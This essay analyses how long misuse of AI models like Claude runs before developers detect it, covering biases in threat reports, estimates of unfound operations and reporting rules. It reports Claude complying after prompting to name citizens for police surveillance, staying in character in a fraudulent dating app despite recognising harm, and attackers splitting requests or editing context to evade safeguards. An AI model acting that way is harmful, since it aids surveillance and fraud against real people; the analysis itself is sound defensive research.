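On 22 October 2024, North Korean hackers who trick programmers into installing malware during fake job interviews created four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of them immediately, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. The hackers were easy to detect because they used network addresses and domains that security researchers had already published. A group with new addresses might well have gained access.

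GTG-5004, a ransomware seller in Britain, advertised kits on criminal forums from 17 January 2025 or earlier. Anthropic thinks the seller couldn't have built them without Claude. If so, the misuse probably began before the first advertisement, but Anthropic doesn't say when it began or when it banned the seller.

Misuse that runs only briefly can still do significant harm. In another case from the same report, a Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write malware, and samples appeared within two hours on VirusTotal, a website where people check suspicious files. Even if the AI company had caught him by the next morning, which would have been fast, it would have been too late.

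### Up to 15 weeks on drone software

The case of GTG-27005 shows how much the measured duration of misuse can depend on what counts as the first misuse. Anthropic describes GTG-27005 as a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, who used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. They wanted the drones to choose their own targets, including people, and to detonate without asking a human. The team trained an image classifier on footage of fighting in Ukraine and tested some of its code on real circuit boards. It claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence, among others, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

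Anthropic dates the start of the project to mid-May 2026, and its report covers only activity it disrupted by the end of August. The project therefore lasted at most about 15 weeks, and possibly much less.

But the team had created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic found nine, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Counting from the oldest account could give a duration of eight months or more for the same operation. That would be the wrong figure for how long the team did weapons work. It would be about right for how long the team broke Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic doesn't allow anyone in Russia to use Claude and the team had disguised its location.

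### How developers choose cases

Developers publish a small selection of the misuse they find. The hacking section of Anthropic's September report describes only six groups. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and those were "just a subset" of the accounts the company banned over that year.

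Choosing notable cases probably makes misuse look longer than it is. Suppose a developer catches 1,000 operations, of which 900 last a day and 100 last a month. The average is about four days. If the developer writes up the ten most striking, they will probably all come from the 100 that lasted a month, and readers will see an average of 30 days. Nobody writes a case study about a man who asked for malware, got a refusal and lost his account by lunchtime. (The North Korean accounts are an exception, and Anthropic included them to show that its automated checks work.)

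The 832 accounts may also over-represent users who were active for a long time. Guru and colleagues chose accounts whose records had enough detail to classify what each user had done, and a user active for weeks generally leaves more detail than one active for an afternoon. They did not publish how long the accounts were active.

They did find that users they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% of the total between the first and second halves of the year, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Changes in duration from one report to the next would be hard to interpret for the same reason, since they could come from the attackers, the developer's tools or the choice of cases.

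### Missing start dates

A developer usually notices an operation partway through and can trace it back only as far as its records go. If it keeps requests for 30 days and catches someone on day 100 of the misuse, it can read requests only from day 70 onward, so it would measure 30 days of misuse instead of 100. Account and payment records may be kept longer, but the developer can't tell from them when the misuse began, as GTG-27005 shows.

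Outsiders can sometimes use other dates to work out the minimum time that misuse lasted. One member of GTG-24015, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn local news into articles for Russian media. The same person spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers only accounts that the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so if Claude helped with the false claims, the misuse lasted at least 64 days.

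The period over which investigators measure misuse is easy to mistake for how long the misuse lasted. A Chinese app studio, GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as people looking for a partner. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these invented people in conversation with at least 25,000 real ones. The studio is very unlikely to have built 20 apps and attracted all those customers in two weeks. Likewise, Anthropic counted DeepSeek's exchanges over 14 days in July, although it had already accused DeepSeek of distillation in February.

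### An example with careless and careful attackers

The remaining bias is that a developer can report only the misuse it has detected. This usually makes misuse appear to run for less time than it does, and the effect can be very large.

Suppose that 200 malicious operations start on the same day and that each continues until the developer detects it. Half are run by careless attackers, and the developer detects each of these at a rate of 0.10 a day, so they last ten days on average. The other half are run by careful attackers and are detected at a rate of 0.005 a day, so they last 200 days on average. The average for all 200 operations is 105 days.

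After 60 days, the developer publishes a report on everyone it has caught so far. With a detection rate of λ per day, the share of operations it has detected after *T* days is

1 − e^(−λ*T*)

and the average duration of those detected operations is

1/λ − *T* e^(−λ*T*) / (1 − e^(−λ*T*))

The number e is about 2.718. The term after the minus sign in the second formula corrects for operations that are still running, which the developer cannot count.

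| | Careless | Careful | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| True average duration | 10 days | 200 days | 105 days |
| Share detected within 60 days | 99.8% | 25.9% | 62.8% |
| Average duration of detected cases | 9.9 days | 28.5 days | 13.7 days |

The report's roughly 126 operations lasted about 14 days on average, less than a seventh of the true figure. Even if every date in the report is correct, the average is too low because about 74 careful attackers are missing and the 26 whom the developer did catch happened to be caught early.

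Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They can correct for it because they know who those patients are, but a developer can't make the same correction because it has no list of the operations it hasn't found.

If the developer waits a year before publishing, it will have caught 84% of the careful attackers, and the average detection time it reports rises to about 65 days. Someone who compared the two reports could easily conclude that attackers had become much better at hiding, even though neither the attackers nor the monitoring had changed.

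The example unrealistically assumes that all attackers start at once. If new operations had started at a steady pace for many years, the developer would now be catching careful attackers who began long ago, and its cases would average the correct 105 days. Widespread misuse of AI models is too recent for that and probably still growing, so real reports are likely to have some of the same bias.

A developer's reports can understate the share of misuse by careful attackers, because their operations run longer before the developer catches them. Suppose one careless and one careful operation start every day, and the developer catches the careless ones after about ten days and the careful ones after about 200. At any moment, about ten careless and 200 careful operations would be running. Careful attackers would account for about 95% of ongoing misuse but only half of the reported cases.

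Careful attackers may do less with a model without doing less harm. Guru and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the number of hacking techniques a user tried with Claude and how dangerous they judged that user to be, and they note that the highest-risk actors "are not always the loudest". They gave GTG-1002 their maximum risk score, although it tried only about as many techniques (30) as dozens of users they rated medium risk.

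Real attackers also stop when they have what they want. A careful attacker who needs only three weeks has about a 10% chance of being detected at the rate in the example, and the customer who drafted a poxvirus grant application with Claude needed about an hour. Reports will miss most misuse that is both careful and brief. This makes published durations too long, and nobody outside the companies can tell how far it offsets the error that makes them too short.

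### Estimating how many operations nobody has found

The amount of misuse that nobody has found can be estimated the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, they conclude that they marked about half of the fish in the lake. For misuse, the cases the developer finds are one catch and the cases outsiders find are the other.

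Suppose a developer finds 40 operations on its own and outsiders, such as journalists and security companies, find ten. Five operations appear on both lists. The developer found five of the outsiders' ten, so it presumably finds about half of all operations, and its 40 are about half of the total:

40 × 10 / 5 = 80

Together the developer and the outsiders know of 45 different operations (40 + 10 − 5), which leaves 35 that nobody has found.

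With so few cases, chance alone makes this estimate very uncertain. Finding five out of ten operations is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from 19% to 81%, which would put the total number of operations between about 50 and 210.

The estimate also assumes that the operations outsiders find are no easier for the developer to find than any others, which is often false. An attacker who sends thousands of requests and hits dozens of companies will attract attention from both the developer and outsiders. Suppose there are 20 conspicuous operations and 120 quiet ones. The developer finds 80% of the conspicuous ones and 20% of the quiet ones, which is 16 + 24 = 40. Outsiders find five of each. The developer will have found about four of their five conspicuous operations and one of their five quiet ones, so the overlap is again five. The formula still gives a total of 80, with 35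 operations that nobody has found, but the true figures are 140 and 95.

The estimate can also be too high if developers and journalists look in different places. If a developer bans a propagandist before he publishes anything, for example, no journalist will find him, so fewer cases appear in both sets. For most kinds of misuse, the bigger problem is probably that both tend to find the conspicuous cases, but I don't expect that to hold for every kind of influence operation.

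Tips cause another problem if the developer counts them as its own finds. Suppose outsiders report all ten of their operations and the developer adds them to its list, which grows to 45. The formula then gives 45 × 10 / 10 = 45, so the developer appears to have found everything. One would therefore have to know how many of the outsiders' cases Anthropic had already found by itself, as well as knowing that between two and seven of its nine influence cases began with outside tips.

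No version of the formula can count operations that neither side can see. If another 50 people plan crimes on models they run on their own computers, and never do anything an outsider would notice, the two lists and their overlap stay the same.

### Comparison with network break-ins

Security companies have for years measured a similar delay called dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before somebody notices. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for the affected organisations. Its annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), gives a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get remote jobs under false identities.

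Mandiant's overall median of 14 days matches the average in the invented example only by coincidence. A median is much less sensitive than an average to a few very long cases. In the example, the true median is about 22 days, although the true average is 105. The intrusions behind Mandiant's median could therefore include a good many that lasted most of a year.

The rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days may not mean that detection got worse. Mandiant (2026) attributes it largely to the number of cases it investigated in 2025 in which intruders hid in network-edge equipment, which often lacks the usual monitoring. Measured dwell time also goes up when investigators get better at finding old intrusions.

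The start date of an intrusion can also be unknown. Kutscher says that intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90. A victim with 90 days of logs would lose the record of how the intruder got in about 300 days before discovering the intrusion.

According to Kutscher, victims' own staff were first to detect the intrusion in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. The other victims learned about it from someone else, sometimes from the attacker, because extortionists have to reveal the intrusion to demand payment.

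Attackers don't tell AI developers that they have misused a model. GTG-2002's ransom notes told the victims about the theft, but the criminal had no reason to tell Anthropic. A developer has to rely on its own detection and on outsiders who happen to learn which model an attacker used.

Intrusions also tend to run longer when outsiders report them. A summary of the Mandiant report on longform.social gives a median of nine days for intrusions that victims found themselves and 25 days for those they learned about from someone else. Outsiders aren't necessarily slower at detection, since they only get the chance to report what the victim's staff have missed. AI misuse that comes to light through tips should also run longer than misuse that developers find themselves, but no developer has published the figures.

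The North Korean workers appear in both Anthropic's and Mandiant's records. Anthropic found many of their accounts after reading public reports about the scheme, then found more with information from private partners. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with already having a job and using the model for daily work, which fits Mandiant's median of 122 days reasonably well.

If Lee's dates are right, Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks, nearly nine times as fast as Mandiant's median for espionage intrusions. This doesn't show that AI developers are that much better at catching spies, because GTG-1002 was extraordinarily active, and the hacker who attacked Vietnamese infrastructure lasted more than twice as long as the median. The two figures also cover different periods, since a spy may misuse a model for weeks to prepare an attack before breaking into a network, and may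 stay in the network long after he stops using the model.

### What developers would have to publish

Mandiant can calculate a median because it collects comparable facts across hundreds of thousands of hours of investigations. A developer could do something similar with four dates for each operation: the earliest misuse in its records, the first time a classifier or a person flagged the account, the day an investigator recognised what was happening, and the ban. It would also have to say whether older records had expired, because otherwise readers couldn't tell whether the earliest recorded misuse was the start of the operation.

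The dates would need to cover every ban of a given kind, or a random sample of them. Guru and colleagues already have summaries of what each of their 832 users did, so adding dates to those would be a natural start, although the collection would still over-represent accounts with detailed records.

To make an estimate from the overlap between outside tips and its own cases, the developer would have to check every tip against those cases before acting on it, and record whether it already knew about the operation. This takes almost no effort, but the developer has to do it at the time, because a year later nobody will remember who found what first.

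These figures would still describe only misuse that somebody found. A developer could learn about the rest by hiring, for example, 40 people to imitate attackers under realistic cover, without telling its investigators who they are. With the mix of careless and careful attackers in the earlier example, it would catch about 25 of them in 60 days. Those 25 would again have run for an average of 14 days, but the developer would also know that the other 15 were still running. Dividing the total time that all 40 had run by the number caught would give about 49 days. This is much closer than 14 to the true average of 105, but still too low because the calculation assumes the same detection rate for careless and careful attackers. Letting the test continue would bring the estimate closer. The main weakness of this method is that hired testers may not hide as well as the best real attackers.

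Another approach is to review accounts at random. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, a review of 100,000 accounts should turn up about ten. If the developer's normal monitoring had already flagged four of those, it probably catches about 40% of the misuse that a reviewer would recognise, though an estimate from such small numbers is very uncertain. Nobody would want employees to read the conversations of 100,000 customers, so software would have to do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's tool Clio, which analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy, led the company to the Russian-speaking malware developer. But software may overlook the same careful users as the classifiers do, and a random review can't include customers whose requests the developer doesn't store.

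Developers have reason to be cautious about publishing detection lags, since a criminal who knew that a company usually took three weeks to detect misuse could plan to finish in two. Annual medians for broad categories, published months late, would reveal much less than the date of every ban. Attackers also learn from their own bans, and a group that has lost hundreds of accounts may already have a better estimate of the lag than the public does.

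## Whether discoveries reach the developer and change its safeguards

A ban stops one user for a while, but it makes later models safer only if the developer also learns what the user discovered and acts on it.

In a hypothetical example, malicious users make 100 dangerous discoveries, and the developer holds a record of 80 of them. It recognises 24 of those 80 (30%) as misuse, works out what the user found in 12 of these, and changes its safeguards in response to 10. So 10 of the 100 discoveries make the models safer. If the developer held a record of all 100, that number would rise only to 12 or 13. If it instead recognised 60% of the 80 as misuse, the number would double to 20.

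### Misuse that leaves no record

Developers have no record of what people do with open-weight models, whose weights are published, on their own machines. How much this matters depends on how good these models are. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by about half a year. On general benchmarks, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind.

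A hacking method that needs the best closed model today should therefore work on a private copy of an open one by next summer. Some misuse lasts longer than that before anyone stops it, as did the nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure. If a developer took nine months to learn about a method today, malicious users might already be repeating it where no developer could see them.

The gap also varies by task. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared several Claude models with Kimi K3, an earlier Kimi model. The drone tests took place in simulation.

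| Task | Best Claude model | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work out where a photograph was taken (median error) | 37 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Find someone's home area from a week of posts (median error) | 20 km | 31 km | 26 km |
| Write software that drops a payload within 5 m of a slowly moving target | 77% of flights | Missed most | 53% of flights |
| Write software that steers a drone into a vehicle | 20% of launches | 0.7% | 1.6% |

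Kimi K3 was nearly as good as the best Claude model at working out where someone lives from their posts, but far behind it at steering a drone. Developers therefore probably have more time to learn from users' attempts to build drones than from their attempts at surveillance, some of which may already have moved to private machines.

Some users run a private model alongside a developer's. Anthropic describes a Chinese defence researcher, GTG-17002, who used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and who changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected the software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could read the requests to Claude but could not see what the private model did.

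### Records that nobody recognises

The users in GTG-14021 left many records. Anthropic linked their accounts to Chinese police and state security and described three operations. A city's cyber police unit used Claude to monitor public opinion and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A police academy student asked for help with a report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing dissent. Claude refused at first but, after more prompting, named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked for details of their events, including the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

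In one of these operations, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic doesn't say which operation it was, but the bureau's daily briefings fit the description well. The bureau did little to disguise its purpose. It wrote a manual for using AI that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving China's national security apparatus.

This is a worse failure than missing a skilled user with a good cover story, because the purpose was visible in the text. A developer can search for refusals, but when the model complies and no classifier flags the conversation, it looks like millions of others. Anthropic eventually found these accounts and is using them to develop new safeguards and train its models.

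Other misuse is hard to recognise because each request looks harmless. GTG-30006, an Iranian user, built malware to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller tasks. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy restricted European goods through China and Hong Kong. The requests were for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which honest procurement managers also routinely ask for.

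The Chinese dating-app studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the deception. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which a customer mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. A developer could search for such reasoning as a warning sign, as long as its models write it out.

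### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

Once a developer has recognised misuse, it still has to work out what the user found. In the broadest published attempt, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts banned for hacking. They summarised what each user had done, extracted the techniques, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

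They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts often multiply such factors, but then a zero on any one factor makes the whole score zero. If an inexperienced user with no malicious intent accidentally got a coding tool to write an attack that spreads by itself, the multiplied score would be zero, although the developer would badly want to know that its model could do this. An added score would still count the model's contribution and the potential impact.

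Most users asked for help with preparation. About two thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28) and accounted for about 8% of its variation. The number of techniques a user tried predicted it no better. An investigator who looked first at the most skilled users, or at those who tried the most techniques, would often have looked at the wrong people.

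Some of the link between lateral movement and risk may come from how Guru and colleagues built the score. A user who is already inside a victim's network will tend to get more points for impact, which raises the total score. The researchers checked for a similar problem with technical skill and found that removing it from the score left the top six users in the same order, but this doesn't rule out the problem for impact.

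As a result, Anthropic updated its classifiers to look for the techniques associated with high scores, and expanded its probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. It is also developing ways to detect long autonomous attacks, which ATT&CK doesn't yet describe. This is good evidence that a developer can learn things from many cases together that no single case would have shown.

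The study is less informative about jailbreaks. ATT&CK lists what attackers do to computers and networks, so it has no category for the wording or cover story they used to get a model to help. Anthropic may analyse those separately, but the published results don't cover them.

### Tests and classifiers built from misuse

The clearest case of misuse changing a developer's safeguards involves conventional weapons. After its November 2025 threat report, Anthropic found people using Claude to develop software for rockets, armed drones and other weapons. Anthropic says it responded by building new classifiers that detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development.

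Anthropic also developed new tests of how useful its models are for such work. In the drone test from the table above, a model writes flight software, receives the results of a simulated launch, and improves the software before trying again, with 12 launches in each trial. Opus 5, the best performer, hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of its launches, but its average over nine settings was 20%. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged or trying to escape.

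Anthropic can now run the same tests on its next model before releasing it. This is what developers hope for from iterative deployment.

But the tests measure what a model can do when it tries, not whether the new classifiers would stop a malicious user. Anthropic gives no figure for how much weapons work the classifiers catch, and expects them to be imperfect because civilian engineers need many of the same skills. For example, someone programming a delivery drone also has to deal with wind and lost satellite signals.

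The distillation campaigns led to more specific changes. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes a stolen copy less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning, because attackers commonly edited that part to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

Many of the other changes in the September report are narrower. After most of the influence operations, Anthropic built automated detection based on the behaviour of the group it had just banned. This should help if the group comes back, but it will probably help much less against someone new who has the same idea and works differently.

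### Bans that came after the product existed

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can write an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement. Anthropic, which calls the case GTG-50027, banned the consultant's account. The ban ended Claude's work on the design, but the platform could keep operating because it runs on local machines with its own language model.

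GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen, used several copies of Claude as an engineering team for three weapons programmes, including a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

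Anthropic says that in its weapons development cases, banning every account it could link to a group shut down the whole operation. That is hard to reconcile with its own evidence that the Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline. The ban took away a capable assistant, and the group may struggle without one, but it doesn't need Claude to run software that Claude has already written.

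Anthropic sometimes catches misuse earlier. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic linked the platform to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. It found the platform in its pilot stage and saw no evidence that the later stages had reached real targets.

Early detection doesn't always stop a discovery from spreading. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 while its attacks were under way and improved its classifiers, but by September 2026, about a year after the ban, the group's method of letting a model carry out one step after another had spread to every kind of attacker Anthropic investigated. Some of them, including the hacktivist with the stolen keys, used public tools such as PentAGI. Anthropic's report may have given a few attackers the idea, but the method is obvious enough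 that many would have found it anyway.

Google also found in September that attackers were moving from simple prompts to more autonomous uses of AI, which left defenders less time to respond (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was saying this activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

### Whether there is much to discover

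A sceptic could reply that developers lose little when misuse stays hidden, because malicious users rarely discover anything new. In October 2025 OpenAI reported no evidence that the hackers it had disrupted used new tactics or gained novel offensive abilities from its models. They mostly added AI to their existing methods. Nearly a year later Anthropic described familiar attacks through stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and fake emails, and said none depended on an entirely novel technique.

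There are some exceptions. A month after OpenAI's report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described novel malware, already in active use, that used AI to change its behaviour while running. In May 2026 the group analysed PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and carries out the taps and swipes that Gemini returns. The same report covered the zero-day exploit that criminals had probably developed with AI. These are only a few examples, and Google also found that AI had produced no breakthrough for influence operations.

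The sceptic is less convincing in treating speed as unimportant. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected it, the agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Spies have always replaced tools that defenders learned to recognise, but doing so used to take time.

Suppose defenders need one day to recognise each new version of a spy's malware. If the spy then takes 30 days to rebuild it, the malware works for one day in every 31, or about 3% of the time. If an AI agent can rebuild it in an hour, the malware works for 24 hours in every 25, or 96% of the time. Faster rebuilding has made the defenders' method almost ineffective, even though the spy has discovered no new technique.

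Similarly, in a new surveillance test, Anthropic gave models simulated social media posts from many accounts and asked which accounts belonged to the same person. A typical set contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished the assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic argues that the cost of analysts' time protects many people from being identified more than any real secrecy does. If so, making this analysis cheaper puts people at risk even though the analysis isn't new.

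The reports also can't show that novel techniques are rare in misuse nobody has recognised. Investigators find known methods more easily because they know what to look for. All 13,873 observations in the study by Guru and colleagues fitted the existing catalogue, yet the researchers say it has no entry for what set the most dangerous users apart. Sorting activity into known techniques helps researchers compare users, but it is a poor way to find unknown techniques.

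OpenAI says a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or modify some code could be innocent or malicious. In one case, a Russian-speaking malware developer got ChatGPT to write separate pieces of code and then probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI could not verify what happened outside its service, so it would not have seen whether the developer did anything new with the finished program.

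I think the sceptic is mostly right about attack techniques, at least in the cases developers have published. But a developer also needs to learn how its own model fails. The people in GTG-14021 found that Claude would help a state security bureau monitor dissidents day after day. Anthropic needed to know that, even though they hadn't invented a new form of surveillance.

### Warnings from other companies and outsiders

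A developer can learn about misuse it missed from another company that noticed it. The dating-app studio used Claude for about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, a different company's small model to suggest replies to its human workers, and an image model to make the profile pictures. The other companies would have seen short replies and edited portraits, neither of which looks like fraud. Anthropic told those companies what the studio was using their models for.

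Published technical details can also help a developer identify malicious accounts. OpenAI connected a group of Chinese-language accounts to hackers that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had described. In at least one case, the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent fraudulent emails. A match like this gives the developer reason to suspect an otherwise ordinary request, such as one for help with a polite email to an academic.

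Sharing doesn't help with misuse that no company has noticed. It also works less well when each company has only a small piece of the evidence, since none may have enough to think a warning worthwhile.

Tips from outsiders can fill some of these gaps, but only if the outsider knows which model was involved. INPACT had invoices that named Claude and ChatGPT. The security company ESET, which first identified PROMPTSPY, could tell that the program used Gemini because it has to contact Gemini to work. But if a scientist drafts a grant application with Claude, a colleague may never find out that a model helped. A public channel for tips is still worth having because it costs little, and unlike most bounty programmes it needn't be limited to a few kinds of flaw.

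*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government clearinghouse that would receive evidence of dangerous AI capabilities from developers and other finders, then send the important reports to people who can prepare defences. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary. The clearinghouse would be useful when a developer's discovery matters to hospitals or power companies that don't know they need to prepare.

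A malicious user won't report to a clearinghouse, so the clearinghouse would learn of a hidden capability only when somebody else found it too. The clearinghouse could still shorten the time between that second discovery and a defence. An intelligence agency that learned of a hidden method by spying on a hostile group could also warn the developer through the clearinghouse, if the agency was willing to reveal what it knew.

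### What the reporting rules cover

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include some kinds of deception by a model, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control over a model.

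Misuse by a customer would normally qualify only if it caused catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. No case described so far is known to have reached that threshold. The reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so the developer doesn't have to report misuse it hasn't noticed. The law also lets members of the public report incidents, which could alert the state to a serious case before the developer knows about it.

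The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers more. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days to report some other harms, such as serious damage to someone's health. The deadline again starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

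The code goes further than SB 53 in asking companies to look for incidents. It suggests that they review police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and make it easier for users and others to report problems. This is the only one of these duties aimed at misuse the developer hasn't noticed. It would work best when the harm is public and someone has linked it to a model. A review of Mexican news in December 2025 would have found officials investigating several breaches, but no sign that an attacker had used Claude.

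Both sets of rules mainly cover harm that has already happened, but a dangerous discovery usually comes before any harm. GTG-10007 found flaws in security products and stored exploits for later. A developer that found such a collection in its records would probably not have to report it under either set of rules until someone used one of the exploits to do serious damage.
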